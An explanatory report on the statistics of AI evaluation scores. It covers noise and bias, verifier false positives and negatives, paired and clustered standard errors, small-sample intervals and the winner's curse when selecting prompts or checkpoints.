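# Choosing and fine-tuning AI systems with noisy or biased evaluation scores

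## Scores, true performance and the two kinds of error

People who build AI systems make many of their choices by comparing scores. To get a score, they run the system on a set of tasks, grade the outputs and average the grades. This procedure is called an evaluation, or eval, and a set of tasks that many developers share is a benchmark. A team building a customer-support assistant might try six wordings of its instructions (the prompt) and keep the one with the highest pass rate. A team training a model saves copies during training, known as checkpoints, and may release the one that scores best, even if it isn't the last. Teams also have to choose whether to switch when a new model comes out. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, teams that already have evals can retune their prompts and switch to a new model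 in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Each model, checkpoint, prompt or setting being compared is called a candidate.

Scores also guide training. In reinforcement learning, a common way to fine-tune a language model, the model produces outputs, an evaluator gives each output a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to increase its expected reward. The adjusted model then produces new outputs and the cycle repeats (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*). The model being trained is called the policy.

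In both uses the developer wants good performance but sees only a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, criticizes the industry for a "highest number is best" mentality. It prints the top result in bold and often does not test whether the lead could be luck. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, sampling noise alone can frequently account for a 2-point gap between two models on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

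### What a score is made of

A candidate's true performance is the average result it would get on the whole population of tasks, under a correct grader. Nobody can observe this directly, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, therefore separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the broader set of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

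True performance here means performance on the wider population of questions, because someone choosing a support assistant cares how it will handle next month's customers. Sometimes only the fixed list of test questions matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving-theory test whose questions are public.

Write sᵢ for the measured score of candidate i and μᵢ for its true performance. Then

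sᵢ = μᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

where bᵢ is bias and eᵢ is noise. Noise is the part of the error that averages to zero when the developer repeats the measurement with fresh questions and fresh outputs. It arises because a particular sample of questions happened to suit the candidate, or because the candidate happened to answer well that day. Bias is the part that remains however often the developer repeats the measurement. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, gives the standard definition: the expected value of an estimate minus the true value. A grader that is too lenient produces bias, and so does a benchmark whose tasks are easier than the ones that matter.

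Miller's own equation has no bias term. He splits the score on each question into a mean and a random part that averages to zero, and he takes the grades as given. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, object that such methods assume the evaluator supplies true labels, which is false when the evaluator is an imperfect language model. This report adds a bias term for that reason.

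The standard error is the typical size of the noise in an average score. For n independent questions, each marked 0 or 1, Miller gives the estimate

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and for marks that can take other values, the variance of the marks replaces s(1 − s). A candidate that scores 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it runs from about 67.2% to 72.8%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the noise takes four times as many questions. Small benchmarks are correspondingly rough: on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates a standard error of about 4 points for a model that solves half of them.

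The formula does not include the bias, bᵢ. A 95% interval is therefore an interval for μᵢ + bᵢ, the average score that the same procedure would give in the long run. If the bias is large, the interval can be very narrow and still be far from the true performance, μᵢ.

### When bias changes the choice

To choose between two candidates, a developer looks at the difference of their scores:

s₁ − s₂ = (μ₁ − μ₂) + (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

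If the two biases are equal, they cancel. Raschka's illustration has three models with estimated accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. Subtracting 10 points from each gives 65%, 60% and 55%, which leaves their order unchanged. The developer still picks the right model, but reporting its accuracy as 65% would be badly wrong. The statistical study *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) goes further and treats unbiasedness as intrinsically unimportant for selection. A perfect selection criterion needs only to give the higher estimate to the candidate with the higher true performance.

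Differential bias, which is bias that differs between candidates, can break that condition. Suppose candidate A has a true accuracy of 70% and candidate B 68%, but the grader's reaction to their styles of answer lowers A's score by 1 point and raises B's by 3. Without noise, A would score 69% and B 71%, so B would rank first even though A is more accurate by 2 points.

More data makes the wrong choice more likely. With separate samples of 100 questions for each candidate, noise is so large that B scores higher only about 62% of the time (on the usual normal approximation). With 500 questions each, B scores higher about 75% of the time, and with 10,000 each, about 99.9%. With an unbiased grader, A would score higher almost exactly as often at each sample size. A larger sample shows more reliably which candidate the grader favours, but in this example the grader favours the worse one. Only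 information about the bias can correct the choice, such as a better grader or a set of answers that people have checked carefully.

### Choosing, estimating and improving

How much an error matters depends on whether the developer is using the score to find the best candidate, estimate how good it is, or improve it. Raschka makes a similar division for machine learning in general and insists that the tasks require different approaches.

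Finding the best candidate requires only the right order, and really only the right name at the top. The natural measure of failure is regret, the true performance lost by choosing wrongly:

regret = μ(best candidate) − μ(chosen candidate)

In the example above, the regret from choosing B is 2 points. If B's true accuracy were 69.9%, the regret would be only 0.1 points, too little to justify paying for thousands more graded answers to avoid the mistake.

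Expected regret is the regret averaged over the noise. With 500 questions per candidate and no bias, the developer picks B about a quarter of the time, so expected regret is about 0.5 points. With the differential bias, expected regret is about 1.5 points and climbs towards 2 as the sample grows. A 2-point gap is close to the worst case for an unbiased test of this size, because mistakes at smaller gaps are more common but lose less performance, and mistakes at larger gaps are rare.

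An estimate of the winner's performance must be accurate because someone will compare it with a fixed standard, such as how reliable an assistant must be to issue refunds. A bias that is the same for every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged but shifts this estimate by the full amount of the bias. Selection also introduces the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true performance.

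Even an accurate average is not enough for the third aim, improvement by training. If a grader wrongly passes ten outputs and wrongly fails ten others, the average is exactly right, but training on those verdicts would reward ten bad outputs and withhold reward from ten good ones. Zhang and colleagues report related work on reward models, some of which look adequate on aggregate measures but distort the direction or relative strength of training updates. As they also note, each update changes the model's next outputs, so a grader's error rate on the original model's outputs may not hold for the trained model's.

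### Who or what assigns the score

The evaluator may be a person, a program, a language model prompted to grade (a judge), or a model trained to give outputs a numerical score (a reward model).

Gold labels, the verdicts treated as correct, usually come from careful human grading. This is slow and expensive, and Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about open-ended work, such as whether a research summary is comprehensive. Programs grade well when success is easy to check, such as whether an answer matches a reference or code passes its tests. They are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that departs from the expected pattern. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and, in the company's view, a better solution for the user, but the evaluation as written marked it as a failure.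 Programs can also make the opposite error, as when a test suite omits a relevant case and passes code that does not do what it should.

Judges can score essays, conversations and other outputs that have no simple check. Their verdicts can vary between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders. Developers usually train reward models on human preferences between outputs and use them mainly to supply rewards during fine-tuning. These models' scores can also have systematic errors, for instance when an answer's length affects its score independently of its content.

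### Measuring the errors of a verifier

Any evaluator that returns a verdict of right or wrong is a verifier, whether it is a test suite, an answer checker or a judge. It can make two mistakes. A false positive is a wrong output that it accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. To count them, a developer compares its verdicts with gold labels. Here is an invented example with 100 answers from one candidate:

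| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 (false negatives) | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 9 (false positives) | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts: 63/70, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects: 21/30, or 0.70. Youden's J, a statistic from medical diagnosis, combines them:

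J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which here gives 0.60. Equivalently, J is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted (0.90 − 0.30). A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a J of 0, even though it would agree with the gold labels on 70 of these 100 answers. A negative J means that the verdicts are systematically backwards, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, note that one could correct this by flipping them.

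The table also shows where the bias in a score comes from. True accuracy is 70%, but the verifier accepts 72 answers, because its nine false positives outnumber its seven false negatives. For a candidate with true accuracy μ, the expected score is

expected score = sensitivity × μ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − μ) = (1 − specificity) + J × μ

Lee and colleagues work through an example of a judge with these same error rates. The judge overstates true accuracy when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 40% would score 54%, because it gives many wrong answers and the judge accepts some of them by mistake. A candidate with a true accuracy of 90% would score 84%.

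So the bias differs between candidates even though the verifier treats them all alike. If J is positive and the error rates are the same for every candidate, the expected scores still rank the candidates correctly because, as Collot and colleagues show, the expected difference between two scores is J times the true difference. Candidates at 70% and 68% would score 72% and 70.8% on average, a gap of 1.2 points instead of 2. The noise hardly shrinks, so a developer would need somewhat more than two and a half times as many questions to tell them apart as reliably as with a perfect verifier.

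The ranking in this example depends on the assumption that the verifier's error rates are the same for both candidates. Suppose the verifier's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.60 on the second candidate's answers, perhaps because that candidate's wrong answers sound more convincing. If nothing else changes, the second candidate's expected score rises from 70.8% to 74%, 2 points above the better candidate's. A gold-labelled sample from the first candidate alone would not reveal this, which is one reason Collot and colleagues want the labelled set to include responses from multiple models.

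## Where random noise comes from and how large it is

The noise in a score has several sources, which need different remedies. Data noise comes from the random choice of test questions. Prediction noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Training noise comes from chance in the training run. A random number called the seed typically sets the starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next within a single run.

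Whether training noise counts as an error depends on the decision. Someone choosing which of two finished checkpoints to release wants the better one, whether good data or a lucky seed made it better. But if the goal is to learn which of two training recipes will do better when used again, a difference caused by the seed is an error, because it may not recur.

### What repeated sampling can reduce

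For a finished model, the law of total variance separates the first two sources. Let A be the mark for one answer. It depends on the question x and on the randomness in the answer, ε. Then

Var(A) = Varₓ( E_ε[A] ) + Eₓ( Var_ε[A] )

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The data variance measures how much the model's success rate differs from question to question. The prediction variance measures how much its answers to one question scatter around that question's success rate, averaged over the questions. If the developer asks n independent questions and averages K answers to each, the score has

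Var(score) = ( data variance + prediction variance / K ) / n

Repeated answers therefore shrink only the prediction part, while new questions shrink both.

Miller considers a case where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the data variance 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. If new questions are available, using the same number of answers to cover more questions reduces the error further. In this example, 1,000 answers give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when they cover 1,000 questions, but 2.2 points when they cover 250 questions four times each. The K answers to one question are not independent tests, so the developer should calculate the standard error from the n question averages rather than from all nK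 marks.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions without first writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends reading off the probability that the model gives to the right option, which eliminates prediction noise.

He also advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. If true/false questions have the same even spread of success rates, then at temperature zero the model always gets right the questions it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong those it used to get right 40% of the time. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now data variance, which repeated answers cannot reduce. Wang observed much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where prediction noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was the larger part at 0.2, with a similar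 total.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable results either. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, from three models in two scaffolds (the programs through which a model uses tools). Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Reported improvements of 2 or 3 points could therefore be noise. Scores on simpler tasks can vary much less. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, three runs of one model at temperature zero had standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. Its documentation warns against using those figures to compare models, because they omit the larger source of uncertainty, which is which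 questions were sampled.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, a developer can subtract their marks question by question before calculating the standard error. This is a paired comparison, and its variance per question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the same questions tend to be hard for both models. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. Pairing can reduce only this data noise, because the two models' random answers to a given question are independent of each other. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the noise from that randomness.

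Suppose model A gets 62% of 500 questions right and model B gets 58%. If their results are treated as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose A alone was right on 60 questions and B alone on 40, with the same outcome for both on the other 400. Pairing the results by question lowers the standard error to 2.0 points, which puts the 4-point gap just past the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A gap beyond this threshold is called significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good models would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

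Wang calculates how small a difference each method can detect on HumanEval for typical pairs of models that solve about half of its 164 problems. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is √2 times the 4 points for a single model, or about 5.5 points, so two models must differ by about 11 points (1.96 standard errors) for the difference to be detected.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance |
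|---|---:|---:|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

So on the same 164 problems, the required lead can be 18 problems or only 3 to 7, depending on the analysis. Pairing takes negligible computation, but it needs the result for each question, and many reports publish only averages.

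### How large the noise is across benchmarks

To find out whether such figures are typical, Wang applied the paired calculation to every pair of models for which he had question-level results, more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks and settings. Where he had several answers per question, he also separated data noise from prediction noise. His plots leave out pairs whose scores are so far apart that the better model is obvious.

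On most benchmarks the total paired noise was predictable from accuracy alone:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the model's accuracy. In words, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For two models that each solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, that is 2.2 points, so with one attempt per task a lead below about 4.4 points isn't significant. The rule is useful for reading published tables, because it requires only the accuracy and the number of questions.

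Wang explains the rule with a simple theory. It assumes that two models have the same success rate u on each question, and that these rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions, so the models almost always succeed or almost always fail on most questions. Since the models answer independently, the variance of their difference on a question is 2u(1 − u). The average of this variance over the distribution is exactly p(1 − p).

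In that theory the difference contains no data noise, and the measurements broadly support this. At ordinary temperatures, between 0.7 and 1, paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question and model, the standard error from data was typically less than half the standard error from prediction. He attributes this to current models learning from similar data by similar methods, so that they find the same questions hard. Because prediction noise is usually the larger of the two, averaging several answers per question can make a paired test much more sensitive.

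The rule underestimates the noise when models score near chance on multiple-choice tests, because two models then behave more like independent guessers. Wang also studied only tests of correctness and did not adjust for questions that come in related groups.

Averaging also affects how models compare in some uses. In one of Wang's examples, model A is right 60% of the time on every question and model B 90%. Their averages differ by 30 points, but both models approach 100% accuracy if each answers every question many times and submits its most common answer. With enough answers, any consistent difference can become statistically significant, however small, so a developer still has to decide how large a difference matters.

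### Why a smooth training curve can mislead

Developers often compare two training methods by plotting each run's score against the number of training steps. Wang reanalyses one such plot, which shows the SWE-bench Verified scores of two runs that start from the same checkpoint. Run B's curve lies above run A's. To test whether this lead would survive a different draw of tasks, he uses the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 500 tasks from the existing ones with repeats allowed. If he draws the tasks separately for each run, A comes out ahead in many of the draws. If he uses the same draw for both runs (paired resampling), B's lead has a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, which is not statistically significant. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raises the z-score to 3.5, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

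The averaging worked so well because data noise was small here, about a sixth as large as prediction noise. However, the result describes a stretch of training rather than the final checkpoint alone. It also compares only one run of each method, so it cannot show whether another seed would have reversed the order.

If data noise had been large, the curves would have been a poor guide, however smooth. The developer puts the same questions to every checkpoint, so if those questions happen to suit run B, they are likely to raise its whole curve. Suppose, in an example adapted from Wang, that two runs have stopped changing and answer 100 true/false questions without any randomness, with A getting 50 right and B 52. Their curves are flat and 2 points apart. Yet each score has a standard error of 5 points, and A could easily score higher than B on another 100 questions. The fluctuations in a curve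 reflect prediction noise and short-term training noise, but not data noise.

For the same reason, the spread of total scores across five runs of a fixed test cannot give a complete error bar. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for confidence intervals of this kind. The method is also an imprecise way to estimate prediction noise. In his simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one that used the results for each question.

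### How much the training run matters

Collecting repeated answers or adding questions, as described above, can't reduce training noise in a comparison of recipes. The developer has to train each recipe again to reduce it, and most developers can afford only a few runs.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, measured how much scores varied between training runs that differed only in their seed. The seed set the starting values of the small added matrices being trained and the order of the data. The recipe, the 1,000 test items and the temperature-zero decoding stayed the same. Sampling error for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences smaller than they could measure.

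Small gains are especially hard to distinguish from random noise. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*, trained a detector of flaws in microscope images three times with different seeds before they compared any methods. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.011 across the three runs. The gains they later reported on outside data were 0.007 and 0.013. The confidence intervals for those gains excluded zero, but they apply to the particular models tested and do not by themselves rule out a lucky training run.

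Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has the same problem at some scales. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracies varied greatly over eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the researchers fixed the order of the data and changed only the initial weights, though accuracy on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag was relatively stable. Averages over many benchmarks can be even steadier. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation of such an average across training seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.56 points for models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters. However, each of those figures comes from only three seeds, too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

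### Questions that come in groups

All the standard errors so far assume independent questions, but many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage or one question translated into several languages. If a model misinterprets a passage, it may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten questions on ten passages.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for surveys and other grouped data. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

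SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄) )

Here sᵢ,c is the mark for question i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. If marks within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the marks are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

The correction for clustering can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so the number of groups alone doesn't determine the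 correction. The same method works for paired comparisons, using the difference between the two models' marks on each question instead of a single model's mark.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of drawing the same number of questions from fewer sources, using GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so the share that contained the target score fell from 99% to 51%.

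Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups, because they estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the test. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, the corresponding figure for 40 tasks was 53% with two repositories and zero with one. Qiu's alternative is to estimate the similarity within groups from earlier results. If ρ is the correlation between marks in the same group and m the number of questions per group, the standard error grows by a factor of about

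√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

For the mathematics templates, ρ was 0.74, so using ten variants per template makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large. Intervals widened by this factor contained the target 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests. On the SWE-bench tests, where ρ was estimated from ten other systems' public results, the corrected intervals contained the target 94% to 95% of the time. The correction was less reliable for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

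### Small test sets

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors to each side relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent marks is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that specialised benchmarks are often too small for this approximation. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. With 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

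They recommend two replacements for a single score. One is the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that standard statistical software includes. The other is a Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. This gives a Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong) distribution for the true accuracy. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%.

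Bowyer and his co-authors compared the methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the CLT contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. In the grouped and paired simulations, only the Bayesian methods designed for those structures came close to 95% on small sets. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian methods, because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that those methods start from. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the CLT ones.

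Miller considers the CLT adequate when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree for benchmarks with thousands of questions but don't name a cut-off. At 100 independent questions, the shortfall they found is small compared with the effect of pairing on HumanEval or of grouping on DROP. At 20 questions, the shortfall can make the interval useless, and the better formula takes no more work.

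### Making decisions from small experiments

Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets and then use the winner to train a large one. The danger is that the small models' order may not hold at the larger scale. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for properties of a benchmark that make such decisions more reliable. They used 30 benchmarks and, according to the conference abstract of *Signal and Noise*, 465 models with between 60 million and 32 billion parameters. (Another version's abstract gives 375.)

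They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by its average score over those checkpoints. Dividing the signal by the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio. They chose checkpoint noise because measuring it requires no extra training. They also ran twenty additional training runs, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and the noise from each source correlated closely with checkpoint noise across benchmarks.

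The measure of usefulness was decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. The main comparison used 25 datasets (300 pairs) and a large model with 1 billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. Like a training curve, this test can't detect the effect of which questions were chosen, because the small and large models answer the same ones. If the questions happen to favour one dataset at both scales, the test counts that as a correct decision.

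Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways of raising the ratio. Averaging each model's score over its last checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. The change was smaller on most individual benchmarks, and accuracy fell slightly on a few. The average is also safer to report than the best checkpoint's score, which tends to overstate performance.

The second approach was to keep only the subtasks with the highest signal-to-noise ratios. Keeping 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping six subtasks from AutoBencher, a benchmark written by a language model, raised it by 5 points. Some of the discarded questions were faulty. Earlier reviewers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 MMLU subjects, and ten of those subjects were among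 the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a developer who cares about all the subjects would risk trading noise for bias, since the best dataset for the 16 subjects may not be the best for the rest.

The largest gains came from changing the metric. Very small models solve almost no hard mathematics problems, so their accuracies are close together and mostly noise. Heineman and colleagues instead measured bits-per-byte: how improbable the model finds the text of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Even a model that never solves a problem can find the right answer more or less improbable. For predictions from models with 150 million parameters to models with 1 billion, the change had these effects:

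| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual metric | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

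With the usual metric, decisions on the two mathematics tests were about as accurate as coin tosses. Switching to a metric based on the probability a model assigns to the correct answers improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. However, the study ranks both the small and the large models by this same metric, so the 90.0% for Minerva MATH measures how well the small models predict which large models will assign higher probability to the correct answers. A developer who wants the large model that solves the most problems would still need to check that this ranking agrees with a ranking by problems solved.

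## Why the highest score overstates the best candidate

The error bars described so far allow for luck in either direction, which suits a candidate that the developer chose before the test. If the developer tests many candidates and picks the highest scorer, luck is more likely to have helped the winner than to have hurt it, so the winner's score tends to exceed its true performance. This is called the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for decisions in general. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

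### How selection turns noise into bias

Suppose the evaluator has no bias, so that sᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ. Let w be the candidate with the highest score. By definition, its score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, and that second score is right on average. So

E[s_w] ≥ E[s_best] = μ_best ≥ E[μ_w]

The last step holds because no candidate is truly better than the best one. The winner's expected score is therefore at least as high as its expected true performance, and the two are equal only if the best candidate always gets the top score. This holds for any pattern of noise. The overstatement is the sum of the average amount by which the top score exceeds μ_best and the expected regret, μ_best − E[μ_w].

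Scores that are each unbiased can still produce a biased result. Over many repetitions of the test, candidate i's errors average to zero. But the developer reports candidate i only in the repetitions it wins, and eᵢ tends to be positive in those. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) note in *Inference on Winners* that people are more likely to select an option when they overestimate it.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose a team tries N prompts that each have a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each one on its own sample of 400 questions. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 points. If the noise is approximately normal, then

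E[s_w] = μ + a_N × SE

where a_N is the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Prompts tried | a_N | Expected top score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.7% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 74.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.7% |

With 20 prompts, the team should expect to report 74.3% accuracy for a prompt whose true accuracy is 70%. Using four times as many questions would halve the overstatement, from 4.3 points to 2.1.

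With 20 prompts, the usual 95% interval around the top-scoring prompt's result contains the true 70% only about 60% of the time, because it fails whenever any of the 20 scores lands more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The excess also doesn't cancel when two teams compare results, because a team that tries 100 prompts will report a score about 3 points higher than a team that tries five, even if every prompt is equally good.

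Large true differences between candidates shrink the overstatement, because luck then has less influence on who wins. For two candidates with the same standard error, independent noise and a true gap of d, it is

√2 × SE × φ( d / (√2 × SE) )

where φ is the standard normal density. With a standard error of 2.3 points, this gives 1.3 points if the candidates are equally good, 0.4 if they are 5 points apart and almost nothing if they are 10 points apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the simulation results in their original paper, report the same pattern.

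In the example with 20 equal prompts, the harm comes from relying on the 74.3% score, for instance to decide that the assistant meets a 73% standard for release. Choosing the top-scoring prompt does no harm, since the prompts are all equally good. Whether the highest-scoring candidate is really the best is a separate question.

### Candidates tested on the same questions

Developers usually test all their candidates on the same questions, so the errors are correlated, as in a paired comparison. If r is the correlation between any two candidates' errors, each error can be split into a shared part and an individual part:

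eᵢ = SE × ( √r × c + √(1 − r) × uᵢ )

Here c and all the uᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part, c, moves every score equally, so it has no influence on who wins and still averages to zero. Selection acts only on the individual parts, which gives

expected excess = √(1 − r) × a_N × SE

For the 20 prompts, the excess falls from 4.3 points to 3.0 if r is 0.5, and to 1.4 if r is 0.9. The reported score still includes the shared luck, so an error bar that covered only the individual part would be too narrow.

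*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measured this overstatement for prompts. It tested two small language models on three text-classification tasks, with 1 to 100 candidate prompts and 20 to 200 test questions. The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of questions. It reached 8.8 points on one task with 100 prompts and 100 questions.

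The study's pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws, according to two estimation methods. The formula above shows how this could happen, since at a correlation of 0.9, 100 candidates produce about the same excess as three independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied. For their number, they contributed far fewer effective draws than handwritten prompts or paraphrases, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

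The number of effective draws matters because one simple correction subtracts the excess expected from that many independent candidates. When the researchers used the full number of prompts, the correction overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction. With the effective number, its mean squared error was as low as or lower than that of every other method they tried. But the effective number is uncertain. With 100 questions marked right or wrong, a standard error cannot exceed 5 points, so four independent draws would give an expected excess of at most about 5 points. The 8.8-point excess on the worst task would take about 16 draws.

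### Two cases from model development

In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ, two sets of factual questions, but only 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions per dataset. Some neighbouring checkpoints also swapped ranks.

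A score near 50% on 36 questions has a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% margin of about 16 points either way, compared with a margin of 4.4 points for 500 questions. If several equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the highest score would overstate accuracy by about 7 points on average with three checkpoints and about 11 with seven. Neighbouring checkpoints probably have correlated errors, so it would take more checkpoints to produce the same overstatement, but a long training run has many to choose from. Selection could easily account for falls of this size.

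It may not fully explain the fall from the 36-question scores, however. Verma also has a second set of 500-question results for the same training version, which average 23.1% across datasets instead of 30.8%. Verma has not resolved the conflict, and suggests that the two evaluations may have differed in their questions, in how they extracted answers or in other details. Such differences could also have contributed to the fall. That version was still the best of its family in both sets.

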